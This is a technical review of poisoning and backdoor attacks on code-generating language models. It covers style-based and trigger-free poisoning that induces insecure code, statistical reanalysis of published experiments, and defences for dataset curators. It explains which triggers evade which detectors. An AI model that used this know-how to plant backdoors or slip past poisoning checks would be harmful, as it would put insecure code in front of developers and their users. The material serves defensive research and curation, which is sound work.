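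One reason may be that the relevant choices are rare. In a pool of very roughly 246,000 files, the researchers found 88 with the choice behind the path traversal flaw and 1,345 with the choice behind cross-site scripting. At those rates, 80,000 clean files would include about 30 with the first choice and 440 with the second, so the 160 poisoned files would outnumber the clean examples only for path traversal. Path traversal was indeed among the easiest weaknesses to induce, and cross-site scripting was the hardest.

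Aghakhani and colleagues suggest instead that the model had seen too little of the insecure code for cross-site scripting beforehand. They found it only seven times in 18,310 repositories, compared with 504 times for path traversal. The trial on unsafe loading supports this explanation, because its success rates were high despite many clean examples (862 in the pool), and its insecure code appeared 87 times.

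Two later studies weaken the case for relying on any one check. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) present the CodeBreaker attack in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*. Their work implies that a clean vulnerability scan does not prove the training data is clean, even if a language model did the scanning. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) found that most of the defences they tried gave little protection. The exception was a method for repairing the finished model.

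### Coding style and the limits of ordinary testing

The attacker in *Poison with Style* fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a secure one. This is model poisoning, so the results do not show what someone could achieve by contributing files. The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, far larger than the models in the earlier studies. Tran and colleagues poisoned it for one of five weaknesses at a time and judged its output with the analyser CodeQL.

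On real scripts chosen for their relevance to improper input validation, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code in 90.9% of cases when the prompt had the trigger style and in 5.8% when it did not. The original model's rate was 3.4% in both conditions. The attack was much weaker for SQL injection, where the poisoned model's rate was 35.3% with the style and 1.1% without it.

Poisoning lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The original model solved 85.4% of them, and the poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%. A user who compared the scores might notice the larger drops, but they would not reveal the cause. Defenders also have to account for developers' prompts that look entirely normal but contain the trigger.

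How much an ordinary test would reveal depends on how common the trigger is. Suppose a share $c$ of the test prompts for the relevant task contain it. If the model gives insecure answers at rate $a$ with the trigger and rate $b$ without it, the tester will on average see a rate of

$$c\,a + (1-c)\,b$$

With the input-validation figures, $a$ is 90.9% and $b$ is 5.8%. If a fifth of the test prompts use the trigger style, the tester sees about 23% insecure answers, which should stand out against the original model's 3.4%. If only one prompt in a hundred uses it, the tester sees 6.7%, which they could easily attribute to ordinary poor coding.

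The same calculation applies to other values of $c$. For a planted token, $c$ is practically zero and the tester sees only $b$, while if the task itself is the trigger, $c$ is one and the tester sees the full effect. For Schuster and colleagues' repository-specific ECB attack by model poisoning, a test set with one file in a thousand from the target repository would show a rate of about 0.4%.

### Triggers that nobody planted

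A contextual trigger can also arise without an attacker. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call natural backdoors in models trained on clean data. They found that such triggers were widespread, with ordinary identifiers pushing the models towards particular wrong outputs. The study as a whole covered six models, including CodeBERT, StarCoder and GPT-3.5, and four tasks: defect detection, code search, code summarisation and code repair.

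The researchers trace some of these triggers to biased training data, in which a name happens to occur mostly with one label or output. Poisoning works by the same mechanism, except that an attacker creates the association deliberately. Natural triggers had weaker effects than planted ones, but inputs containing them were harder to tell apart from clean inputs in the models' internal vectors.

Finding a trigger in a finished model therefore does not prove that someone poisoned it. The study does not show that clean code generators have natural triggers for insecure code, since none of its tasks involved writing a program with a security flaw. Clean generators quite possibly do have such triggers, because insecure habits are probably more common in some kinds of project than in others.

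### Whether these attacks are "trigger-free"

Researchers disagree about whether to call these attacks trigger-based. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, writes that TrojanPuzzle and the attack of Cotroneo and colleagues "no longer depend on explicit triggers". But Aghakhani and colleagues describe a "trigger context" in TrojanPuzzle, their own attack, and Rubel and colleagues use "trigger-only" for the version of Schuster and colleagues' attack that targets particular developers.

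The argument for calling these attacks "trigger-free" is that nobody tampers with the developer's input. Fendley and colleagues point out that an attacker may modify inputs in the training data without changing the inputs to the finished model. A filter that looks for strange tokens in prompts cannot detect such an attack, or one whose poisoned samples have unaltered descriptions.

The objection to calling these attacks "trigger-free" is that the name would give testers false confidence. Plain requests for the right task should expose an attack that has no trigger, but they won't expose a model that writes insecure code only in one formatting style or one company's files and answers the same request securely everywhere else.

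A better test is to keep the task the same and change the context. If the insecure answers then disappear, the attack has a trigger, however ordinary it looks. By this standard, *Poison with Style* and the repository-specific attacks are backdoors with contextual triggers. The version that Schuster and colleagues aimed at every file is a borderline case because its trigger is the choice of an encryption setting, which a tester cannot remove without removing the task. Tran and colleagues make a similar point, criticising it for lacking stealth because it activates whenever a developer uses an encryption interface.

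Improta uses "triggerless" for experiments in which every poisoned sample paired an unaltered description with insecure code. A check's results on those samples are weak evidence of how well it would detect a trigger based on style or on one repository, because inputs poisoned that way share a feature that a detector might be able to find.

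## Poisoning with no trigger

An attacker can also leave the developer's request unchanged and alter only the code that answers it. *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (Improta, 2023) outlined such an attack on models that write code from a description, and Cotroneo and colleagues measured how well it works. Their experiment was small, so readers need the counts as well as the percentages.

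### What changes in the training pair

A backdoor attack and a trigger-free attack start from the same clean pair $(x, y)$ but change different parts of it:

$$\text{backdoor: } (x, y) \rightarrow (t(x), r(y)) \qquad\qquad \text{trigger-free: } (x, y) \rightarrow (x, y')$$

In the backdoor attack, $t$ adds the trigger to the description and $r$ makes the code insecure. The trigger-free attack leaves the description $x$ unchanged and pairs it with $y'$, insecure code that does the same job as $y$.

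Cotroneo and colleagues call the two versions of the code "semantically equivalent", which holds only for ordinary use. If $B$ is the set of inputs that a program normally receives, then

$$y(b) = y'(b) \quad \text{for every } b \in B$$

but there is some hostile input outside $B$ that $y$ rejects and $y'$ accepts. For other flaws, such as a short encryption key, the difference lies in how easily someone can break the result. A developer's tests usually draw on $B$, so both versions pass.

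The two attacks also teach the model different things. A backdoored training set is consistent, because clean inputs go with secure code and triggered inputs go with insecure code. In a trigger-free attack, the poisoned pairs contradict any clean pairs for the same task. If the set contains $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean samples of that task, the poisoned share is

$$q = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c}$$

This is the fraction used earlier to explain why rare triggers are easy to learn, except that $n_c$ now counts every secure answer to the same kind of request. If the model simply learned the proportions in its data, it would give the insecure answer about a fraction $q$ of the time.

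### The experiment

Cotroneo and colleagues built the PoisonPy dataset from SecurityEval and LLMSecEval, two existing collections for testing the security of generated code. It has 823 different pairs of an English description and a Python snippet. Of these, 568 have only secure code. The other 255 have an insecure snippet and a secure version, which the researchers wrote using MITRE's recommended fix. They could therefore change the poisoning rate by swapping secure and insecure versions, without changing the descriptions or the size of the training set.

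The insecure snippets cover 24 CWEs, which the researchers sorted into three groups:

- Taint propagation (13 CWEs, 109 snippets) means that the program uses data from a user without checking it, as in SQL injection.
- Insecure configuration (4 CWEs, 73 snippets) includes skipped certificate checks and badly managed privileges.
- Data protection (7 CWEs, 73 snippets) includes weak encryption and unsafe loading of stored data.

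The researchers trained three models. Seq2Seq is a recurrent network, which they trained from scratch. CodeBERT and the 220-million-parameter version of CodeT5+ are Transformers pre-trained on large amounts of code, and the researchers fine-tuned them on PoisonPy.

Each experiment used poisoned samples from one group of flaws, ranging from 5 to 40 samples in steps of five. There were 72 experiments, covering three models, three groups and eight poisoning rates. The rates ranged from about 0.7% to 5.8%, which implies a training set of roughly 690 pairs.

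The test set held 100 further descriptions, each of which could lead a poisoned model to write insecure code: 34 for taint propagation and 33 for each of the other groups. An attack counted as successful on a prompt if the output had any flaw from the poisoned group.

The table shows the results with 20 poisoned samples, or 2.9% of the training data. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and the number of prompts in each group.

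| Model | Taint propagation | Insecure configuration | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 14 of 34 (41%) | 12 of 33 (36%) | 11 of 33 (33%) |
| CodeBERT | 4 of 34 (12%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 11 of 33 (33%) |
| Seq2Seq | 3 of 34 (9%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |

Without poisoning, none of the three models wrote any insecure code on these tests. Adding more poisoned samples generally made the attack more effective. For the two pre-trained models, every five extra samples raised the success rate by 5.3 percentage points on average, or about two more prompts out of 33. The highest success rate was about 81%, or roughly 27 of 33 prompts, with less than 6% of the data poisoned.

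Averaged over all rates and groups, the attack succeeded on 37.4% of prompts with CodeT5+, 24.2% with CodeBERT and 9.9% with Seq2Seq.

### How much the counts can bear

The 41% for CodeT5+ represents successes on 14 of 34 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) of about 26% to 58%. CodeBERT's 4 of 34 has an interval of about 5% to 27%, so the two models probably differed on taint propagation. CodeT5+'s three results are too close to rank the groups.

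Seq2Seq's results are weaker still. It gave three insecure answers in 33, compared with none before the attack, which could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.24). Across all three groups, it gave eight insecure answers in 100, compared with none before the attack (p ≈ 0.007), so the attack probably had some effect on this model too.

These calculations treat the prompts as independent and account only for the choice of prompts, not for variation between training runs. That variation can be large when a model learns from a few hundred examples, and it can't be measured here because each of the 72 combinations was run only once.

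Several of the researchers judged all the outputs by hand, because existing analysis tools need complete programs and the models often produced fragments. They inspected each snippet independently and then settled the few disagreements. This was reasonable, but there were some 2,400 snippets from poisoned models, and the paper does not mention whether the judges were kept from knowing which model had produced each one. A judge who knows that a model has learned from insecure code may look harder for flaws in its output.

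Cotroneo and colleagues say that a successful attack produces code that is both correct and insecure, but their success rate measures only whether the code is insecure. Some of the 14 insecure answers may not have worked, and a developer would have been less likely to keep those.

The figures also do not show how selective the attack was, because the published rates cover only the group the researchers poisoned. A model that learned to write insecure encryption code may or may not have also learned to handle user input insecurely.

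### Whether code quality stayed the same

An attack would be easy to detect if it made a model noticeably worse at programming. To check for this, Cotroneo and colleagues compared each output with a reference solution using edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They converted the distance to a score, where 100% means the texts are identical. The score after the attack is an average over all poisoning rates and groups.

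| Model | Score before (%) | Score after (%) | Change (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 48.2 | 47.6 | −0.6 | 0.103 |
| CodeBERT | 46.0 | 46.6 | +0.6 | 0.108 |
| Seq2Seq | 26.8 | 29.7 | +2.9 | below 0.0001 |

Cotroneo and colleagues conclude that the attack is undetectable in the pre-trained models because neither change in quality is statistically significant. But a p-value of 0.10 means only that the data do not rule out zero change. To show that quality stayed the same, they would have needed to decide in advance how large a change would matter and then show that the real change was smaller.

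The published numbers allow a rough version of that test. Working back from the p-values gives a 95% interval of about −0.1 to +1.3 points for CodeBERT and −1.4 to +0.1 for CodeT5+. This supports a claim of almost no change better than a claim of no change, since a change of more than 1.5 points is unlikely in either model and few users would notice a smaller one.

Edit distance is also a poor measure here because it compares text, and an insecure snippet can differ from a secure one by a single word. A completely successful attack would barely change the score. Running the code would be a better test of whether a developer would notice a loss of quality.

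Seq2Seq's score went up after the attack. The researchers' explanation is that weak models handle short examples better, and insecure snippets tend to be shorter (24 tokens on average, against 31 for secure ones) because they leave out security checks.

### What drives the success rate

Cotroneo and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in the success rate each factor accounts for. The poisoning rate accounts for 37%, the choice of model for 35%, and the group of flaws for 4%. Combinations of these factors account for the rest.

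The first two shares depend on what the researchers chose to compare. They varied the amount of poison eightfold and included one model far weaker than the others, so both factors could have large effects. Comparing two similar models would have produced a smaller share for the choice of model.

They infer that pre-trained models are more vulnerable than models trained from scratch. That may be right, but Seq2Seq also has a different architecture and writes much worse code. Across the experiments, the success rate rose with the quality score (a correlation of 0.44), which suggests that a model needs some skill to reproduce an insecure snippet. Isolating the effect of pre-training would require training the same architecture with and without it.

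The type of flaw seems to have had a modest effect on success, although Cotroneo and colleagues say it had no influence. Four per cent is small, but average success rates differ fairly consistently: 28.5% for data protection, 24.1% for insecure configuration and 18.9% for taint propagation. If the three-way interaction between factors is used to estimate random noise, an F-test on the published shares gives a p-value of about 0.001. They suggest that attacks using taint propagation succeed less often because the snippets are longer and so harder to reproduce.

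Another possible reason is the share $q$. The data protection group had 73 insecure snippets and 33 test prompts. If the prompts came from those 73 pairs, 40 were left for training, which is also the largest number the researchers poisoned. They say they stopped there because they had run out of insecure samples. So at an overall rate of 5.8%, the attack had probably replaced every training sample in the group that had an insecure version. The same arithmetic applies to insecure configuration. Taint propagation had 109 snippets, which leaves 75 for training, so 40 poisoned samples were only about half of them.

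On this reading, 20 poisoned samples made $q$ about 50% in the two smaller groups and 27% in taint propagation. The pre-trained models' success rates were 27% to 36% in the smaller groups, and 12% and 41% in taint propagation. The fraction is only a rough guide. The groups are broad, and some of the 568 other pairs may also have taught the models secure habits.

The 81% figure comes from an attack that had probably replaced most or all of the secure examples for the tasks in question. That is realistic for a small fine-tuning set that someone downloads from a stranger, but much less so for a public collection with thousands of secure examples of the same task. The figure therefore does not show that an attacker who controls 6% of any dataset can corrupt four-fifths of the relevant answers.

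The poisoning experiment used training sets of fewer than 700 functions. Improta and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the experiment, later described these sets as unrepresentative of the data used in practice.

Aghakhani and colleagues' test with a doubled fine-tuning set is some evidence that adding clean data does not strongly dilute the poison. However, the test concerned code completion, and for some flaws the added files contained few secure examples of the relevant choice. How quickly clean data weakens a trigger-free attack is an open question that matters a great deal for large datasets.

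### What the attacker gains and gives up

Without a trigger, the attacker doesn't need access to the developer's prompt to insert an odd token, because the developer sets off the attack by asking for help with an ordinary task. Cotroneo and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a small part of the training data but knows nothing about the model or how its owner trains it.

The attacker leaves the descriptions unchanged, so searching them for rare words or unusual phrasing won't reveal the poisoning. A single description paired with insecure code also looks like an honest mistake, which gives the attacker a plausible excuse.

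Without a trigger, however, the attacker loses control over who is affected. Anyone who asks the model to do the targeted task may get the insecure code, including security researchers and the model's developers. A backdoor can be far more selective, as in the coding-style attack by Tran and colleagues. The trigger-free method is therefore poorly suited to an attacker who wants to reach one company without alerting others.

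The insecure code also stays in the dataset, where a reader or a static analyser can find it. Cotroneo and colleagues thought scanning large datasets this way was mostly impractical, because it takes too long and many samples are fragments. Improta and colleagues have since run Semgrep over 4.4 million functions, so time is less of an obstacle than it seemed. Accuracy is still a problem, since Improta and colleagues found that common detection methods missed many trigger-free samples.

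Ordinary prompts can expose the behaviour as well. Suppose a poisoned model gives an insecure answer to a third of requests for some task, as CodeT5+ did for data protection with 20 poisoned samples. The chance that five independent requests bring out at least one insecure answer is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 87\%$$

The same five requests would reveal little or nothing about a well-made backdoor. To detect trigger-free poisoning, the tester still has to pick the right task and needs a baseline. If an untampered model makes the same mistake a fifth of the time, five requests to it will produce at least one insecure answer in 67% of cases.

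### Larger models and later work

The models in the 2024 experiment are tiny by current standards, and their task was narrow, with descriptions averaging ten tokens. Before training, the researchers removed common words and replaced specific names and values with numbered placeholders. This made the requests more alike than those of real developers, so a model that learned an insecure answer to one request could more easily apply it to others.

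In a 2025 follow-up, Improta extended the dataset to 1,610 pairs and increased the number of different tokens in the descriptions from 760 to 3,141. CodeT5+ still scored about 48% for similarity to the reference code, but CodeBERT's score fell from 46% to about 10%. CodeBERT's earlier results may therefore be partly due to the simplicity of the first dataset. Improta tested detection but did not report new attack success rates, and warns that the results may not carry over to larger models.

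Improta originally planned to compare three cases: poisoning a model trained from scratch, poisoning only the fine-tuning data, and poisoning the pre-training data before fine-tuning on clean data. Cotroneo and colleagues tested only the first two in their 2024 experiment. The third is important because many teams fine-tune a base model whose training data they have never seen. Clean fine-tuning data might correct the model's tendency to generate insecure code, but perhaps only if it covers the same task.

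Yan and colleagues, who needed poisoned models to test a scanner, came closest to a larger replication. They reproduced four earlier attacks, with and without an explicit trigger, on 7-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. According to their description of the set-up, 42 of the models had trigger-free poisoning, at rates of 1% to 5%. The flaws were cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks and programs that accept connections from any network.

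In another series, they varied the share of trigger-free poison in a fine-tuning set of 80,000 examples from 0.175% to 4.2%, or about 140 to 3,360 samples. Across 20 ordinary prompts, the attack succeeded more often as the poisoning rate rose. The basic pattern from 2024 therefore also appears in a model about 30 times the size of that CodeT5+ and trained on over 100 times as many examples.

This attack is different, though, because these models completed code that a developer had already begun, so the surrounding program indicated the task. Cotroneo and colleagues' models received only a short description. Yan and colleagues also trained six larger models, with 14 to 34 billion parameters, but all six had explicit triggers.

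The evidence on whether model size alone affects susceptibility to poisoning is mixed. Fendley and colleagues cite a study in which the largest language models were the most susceptible, though this may not hold for trigger-free attacks. In Aghakhani and colleagues' completion tests, a model with 2.7 billion parameters was slightly less susceptible than one with 350 million. A stronger model can reproduce an insecure snippet more reliably, but its training data probably also included many more secure answers to the same request. Which effect matters more may depend on the task.

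### Deliberate and accidental flaws

A poisoned training pair $(x, y')$ can be identical to one written by a careless programmer, so the pair does not show whether $y'$ is insecure on purpose or by accident. The model learns from both in the same way.

Poisoned code and ordinary public code also share many of the same kinds of flaw. The five most common types of security fault that Improta and colleagues found in public Python code were unsafe loading of stored data, SQL injection, eval injection (running a user's text as code), command injection and weak cryptography. All five are among the 24 CWEs that Cotroneo and colleagues used for poisoning. They deliberately chose common weaknesses, so a curator who looks only for unusual flaws would miss this kind of attack.

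Accidental flaws also make it harder to attribute insecure code to poisoning. In the 2024 experiment, models trained on secure PoisonPy samples wrote no insecure code, so every insecure answer was counted as the attacker's work. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) tested models that nobody had deliberately poisoned for the study, using *CyberSecEval*, a set of security tests for code generators. It found the flaw that each test was looking for in 12.8% of the code from CodeLlama-7B and 22.7% of the code from StarCoder2-15B.

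Suppose such a model gives 7 insecure answers to 33 prompts before an attack and 12 afterwards. CodeT5+ also gave 12 for insecure configuration, but there the comparison was with zero. With a baseline of 7, the p-value is about 0.28, so a tester could not tell the attack's effect from chance. Detecting an attack can therefore take far more prompts on a real model, which already gives some insecure answers, than on one that gives none.

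Comparing a model with others may help detect poisoning that has no trigger. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable. The models differed only slightly and made much the same mistakes, which the paper traces to patterns in their shared training data. If one model often makes a mistake that the others avoid, an accidental flaw in the shared data is a less likely cause. But a mistake that all the models make could still come from poisoning, because poison in a widely used public dataset would reach every model trained on it.

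Repetition in the data is another possible sign of poisoning. Jahanshahi and Mockus found 19,944 files with known vulnerabilities, which involved 6,947 catalogued cases, or fewer than three files per case. Such accidental flaws are scattered across many projects and programs. Targeted poisoning has to repeat one insecure habit often enough for the model to learn it, so a cluster of similar requests with the same insecure answer is worth checking, especially if the samples arrived together. A popular tutorial containing a mistake could also produce such a cluster by accident.

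Scattered flaws also seem less effective at training a model to write insecure code. Tran and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on vulnerable open-source code didn't work for their attack. They attributed this to the code's low quality and varied functionality, which is consistent with the idea that consistency matters more than the amount of insecure code. Accidental flaws can still do harm, since faulty output dropped after Improta and colleagues cleaned their training set. Xia and Alalfi made a similar comparison, but it adds little because they used only five prompts and most of the output was broken.

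Whether a flaw was deliberate matters most to the curator, because a deliberate flaw makes everything else from the same contributor suspect, including samples that no tool has flagged.

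## Checking training data for planted triggers

Every poisoned sample in a backdoor attack has to contain the trigger, so a curator can look for it without knowing anything about the insecure code paired with it. The simplest checks work on the text of the samples. A curator can rename identifiers, remove dead code, and then search the rest for words or lines that don't fit their surroundings.

### Renaming identifiers

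Consistent renaming replaces each name a programmer chose with a neutral one everywhere it appears. The program runs as before, but a trigger hidden in a variable or function name disappears. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, consider identifier triggers easy to defeat this way. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't measure it, because their experiments test other defences. It also doesn't extend to triggers in dead code or in the names of library functions, which a curator can't change without breaking the program.

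Renaming also removes information that models use. In an example from *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (Ghannoum and Ghafari, 2025), changing one variable's name made a model label a counting function as a sorting function. A code generator trained on fully renamed code would presumably also learn to write programs full of neutral names, which few developers would want.

### Removing dead code

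Compilers routinely delete code that they can prove will never run. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi considered using this against their own dead-code triggers and concluded that it would not be enough. A compiler must prove that a condition is always false before deleting the branch it guards, and compilers only use quick, simple analyses. Clang, a widely used C compiler, could not rule out a condition that contradicts basic trigonometry, even at its highest optimisation level. JBMC, a Java verifier with a much more powerful logical solver, failed on the same example. Better tools can find more unreachable branches, but no tool can find every one in every program, because that would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

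Ordinary code-quality tools do no better. In *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested two Python tools, Vulture and Pylint, on four kinds of planted dead code. Neither tool marked any of it as dead or unreachable. Both mainly detect unused variables, functions and classes, whereas the planted code was behind conditions that are never true or in loops that never run.

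Finding dead code would not prove an attack, since honest programmers leave it behind too. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 clean snippets containing dead code with 20 poisoned ones. The dead code in the clean snippets fitted its surroundings better, which suggests searching for code that looks out of place, but the sample was very small.

### Words that look out of place

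The crudest check is to look for code that does not parse. In the CodePoisoner study by Li and colleagues, a parser caught every sample poisoned with the older BadNet method, which inserts a stray word into the program. It caught none of the samples poisoned with the other four methods.

ONION, a method designed for ordinary text, looks for words that make a passage less predictable. It deletes each word in turn and calculates

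$$\delta_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole passage and $p_i$ is the perplexity without word $i$. A large $\delta_i$ means that the passage reads more naturally without the word, which may therefore be a trigger.

This works badly on code. In Li and colleagues' tests, with 2% of the data poisoned through renamed identifiers, ONION had a recall of 56% and a precision of 2.1%. It therefore flagged about 53% of the dataset, which is little better than flagging samples at random. In Sun and colleagues' tests, it flagged clean samples more often than poisoned ones. Many harmless words are hard to predict in the snippet where they occur, and ONION judges each snippet separately.

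### Adding up the evidence across a dataset

Sun and colleagues kept the idea of deleting words but combined the results from all the samples. Their method, KillBadCode, has four steps:

1. Train a small language model on about 2,000 clean snippets. It predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the three before it.
2. Delete each token of each sample in turn, and record how much more predictable the rest becomes.
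3. Add up these gains for each distinct token over the whole dataset.
4. Treat the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers, and remove every sample that contains one of them.

If $e(s)$ is the model's average surprise at sample $s$ (its cross-entropy) and $s_{-i}$ is the sample without its $i$-th token, the total for a token $w$ is

$$G(w) = \sum_{s} \; \sum_{i:\, s_i = w} \max\big(0,\; e(s) - e(s_{-i})\big)$$

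A trigger's total oddness keeps growing because it looks odd in most of the poisoned samples, while a harmless word may look odd in just one snippet.

A small model worked better than a large one. In one test on defect detection, recall was 100% with both the small model and the much larger CodeLlama, but the

small model flagged 3.8% of the clean samples and CodeLlama flagged 92.9%. Sun and colleagues think that larger models use so much context that they don't assign triggers a very low probability.

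In the main experiments, the researchers poisoned 1% of the data for each of four tasks. They used five kinds of trigger, three based on identifiers and two on dead code. Reported recall was 100% in all 20 combinations of task and trigger. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns show how often a trigger worked before and after the researchers removed the flagged samples and retrained the model.

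| Task | Clean samples flagged, average | Clean samples flagged, range | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 10.1 | 3.0 to 23.4 | 99.2 | 33.5 |
| Clone detection | 9.1 | 2.5 to 15.6 | 100 | 4.0 |
| Code repair | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.8 | 100 | 3.8 |
| Code search | 6.1 | 1.1 to 20.3 | – | – |

The 33.5% for defect detection is close to the 30.8% for an unpoisoned model, which also misclassifies many faulty programs as sound. In code search, the trigger had moved snippets to the top 5% of the results on average, and the clean-up returned them to around the middle. Performance on clean inputs fell by less than 0.3 points in every task.

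The recall may not have been perfect. In one code repair test, the retrained model still produced the attacker's program for 15% of triggered inputs. An unpoisoned model never produced it, so some poisoned samples probably remained in the training data.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the published precision suggests. Most precision figures are above 85%, but they are consistent with a dataset that has about as many poisoned samples as clean ones. The paper's abstract gives an average false-alarm rate of 8.3%, while the 20 individual rates average 6.8%. Even at 6.8%, if 1% of the samples were poisoned, only about one flagged sample in eight would be poisoned. In the worst case, defect detection with renamed identifiers, a curator would discard about 5,100 clean functions to remove 219 poisoned ones.

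KillBadCode also can't show whether an attack took place, because it always selects ten tokens and would remove samples even from a clean dataset. Its results depend heavily on how the code is split into tokens. With CodeBERT's tokeniser, average recall on defect detection fell from 100% to 8%. It also does not cover comments or other text outside the code, which matters for code generators because their triggers may be in the description.

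Tsai and colleagues came closer to the data that code generators learn from, because they tested descriptions paired with Python code. Their method, DePA, scores whole lines. It removes one line at a time and measures the perplexity of the description together with the remaining code. The score of line $i$ is the average over all the versions that still contain it:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \text{PPL}(\text{description} + \text{code without line } j)$$

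Here $n$ is the number of lines and PPL is the perplexity. DePA flags a sample if any line scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average for that sample.

With dead code planted in 5% of the samples, DePA's average F1 was 0.28, compared with about 0.095 for flagging every sample. At that score, if DePA caught at least half of the poisoned samples, fewer than one in five of the samples it flagged were poisoned. It was much better at locating the planted lines in samples known to be poisoned, with an average accuracy of 85%. That makes it more useful for examining a suspicious sample than for screening a large dataset.

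### Testing how a model reacts to a word

CodeDetector, the defence that Li and colleagues published alongside CodePoisoner, looks for words that change a model's behaviour. The curator first trains a model on the suspect data, then uses a technique called integrated gradients to estimate how much each word in a sample contributed to the model's output. CodeDetector scales the scores within each sample and keeps the words that score above 0.5.

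Most of these words are important for legitimate reasons, so the second step tests whether they do any harm. CodeDetector inserts each word into every sample of a separate test set and measures the model's performance again. If $p$ is the original performance and $p_w$ is the performance with word $w$ inserted, it treats the word as a trigger when

$$\frac{p - p_w}{p} \geq 0.3$$

It then flags every training sample that contains the word. If no word passes this threshold, it classifies the dataset as clean, which KillBadCode never does.

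Li and colleagues tested CodeDetector on CodePoisoner's three tasks, again with 2% of the data poisoned. They report one result for each kind of trigger, shown below in per cent. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Trigger | Recall | Precision | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray word (BadNet) | 100 | 99.5 | under 0.1 |
| Renamed identifier | 100 | 89.4 | 0.2 |
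| Constant replaced by an expression | 100 | 86.6 | 0.3 |
| Dead code | 100 | 73.5 | 0.7 |
| Snippet written by a language model | 40.8 | 37.7 | 1.4 |

These are the best detection figures for any text check described so far, and achieving them requires very little clean data. The exception is the varied snippets written by a language model, some of which CodeDetector found only because the model repeated certain words.

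The results for dead code may not hold for every version of that trigger. Sun and colleagues tested a backdoor in a clone-detection model, using grammar-generated dead code as the trigger. The complete trigger made the model's performance collapse, but no single word from it lowered F1 by more than 0.01, far too little for CodeDetector to flag. Their reimplementation of CodeDetector also performed poorly overall, although they could not get its developers to check it.

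CodePurify, by Mu, Wang and colleagues (2024), works the other way round. It hides parts of a sample to see which of them the model's answer depends on. First, it makes a copy of the sample for each identifier and each statement, with that element masked. It then measures how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes:

$$I_i = \big|\,M(X)[Y] - M(X_i)[Y]\,\big|$$

Here $M(X)[Y]$ is the model's confidence in answer $Y$ for the full sample $X$, and $X_i$ is the sample with element $i$ masked. For longer outputs, such as a repaired function, the confidence is an average over the tokens.

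In a poisoned sample, the answer should depend almost entirely on the trigger, so one element has a large $I_i$ and the others have small ones. In a clean sample, the changes should be more evenly spread. CodePurify measures the spread by turning the scores into shares and calculating their entropy, which is low when one share dominates:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{I_i}}{\sum_j e^{I_j}}, \qquad H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

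If $H$ is below a threshold, CodePurify treats the highest-scoring element as the trigger. CodeBERT then replaces it with something harmless, and the model produces a new output.

The published formula makes the shares so similar that $H$ can't fall below about 0.58 for a sample with two or more elements, yet the recommended default threshold is 0.1. Anyone who uses the method should therefore set the threshold from clean samples, as Mu and colleagues did in their experiments.

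The CodePurify paper tested four triggers (three kinds of dead code and one renamed identifier) against CodeBERT and CodeT5 on defect detection, clone detection and code repair. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was at least 98.9%. With CodePurify, it fell to about 2.5% for code repair and 17% for clone detection. For defect detection, it fell to 4% with CodeT5 but only to 44% with CodeBERT, though some of that 44% is probably ordinary error. Performance on clean inputs dropped by at most 1.5 points.

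Mu and colleagues used CodePurify to protect finished models from triggered inputs. They suggest that it could also screen training data but left that test for later, so its value to a curator is unproven. They also don't report how many poisoned samples it detected or how many clean ones it flagged. When they skipped the entropy test and purified all inputs, the quality score for clean code repairs fell by 25% with CodeBERT and 32% with CodeT5, which is a reason for curators not to alter every sample as a precaution.

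A curator could also train a classifier on samples already known to be poisoned. Ghannoum and Ghafari's CodeGarrison was 93.5% accurate on four attacks it had seen in training. When they withheld one attack at a time from training, accuracy on the withheld attack was above 92% for three of them but 60.9% for the fourth. A classifier that performs well on known attacks may therefore do poorly on a new one.

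### When the trigger is a matter of style

Most of these methods assume that the trigger is something extra in the code. Ye and colleagues studied coding-style triggers, where the poisoned samples use one valid construction in place of an equivalent one. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on each of four tasks with CodeBERT.

They compared these triggers with three kinds of inserted trigger, using four detection methods that examine a model's internal representations, including spectral signatures. On CodeT5, the methods caught an average of 18% of the style-poisoned samples and 52% to 66% of those with inserted triggers. On StarCoder, the averages were 21% for style-poisoned samples and 54% to 62% for those with inserted triggers.

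The study's abstract instead describes the detection rate as "over 25.13% lower" for style triggers. The body of the paper gives 25.13% as an upper limit on the average detection rate in the CodeBERT tests, so the abstract seems to misstate a rate as a difference. Many clean samples were also flagged. With 10% of the data poisoned and CodeT5's average detection and false-alarm rates, only about 19% of the flagged samples would be poisoned.

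Enforcing a uniform style helps only if the rules cover the trigger. In one test, converting the trigger's construction to a different form throughout the data cut the attack's success rate from 89% to 7%, but a rule about an unrelated construction made no difference. Imposing the trigger's own style on all the code raised the success rate to 99%. That increase is hard to reconcile with another experiment by the same researchers, in which an attack became weaker as more clean samples shared the trigger.

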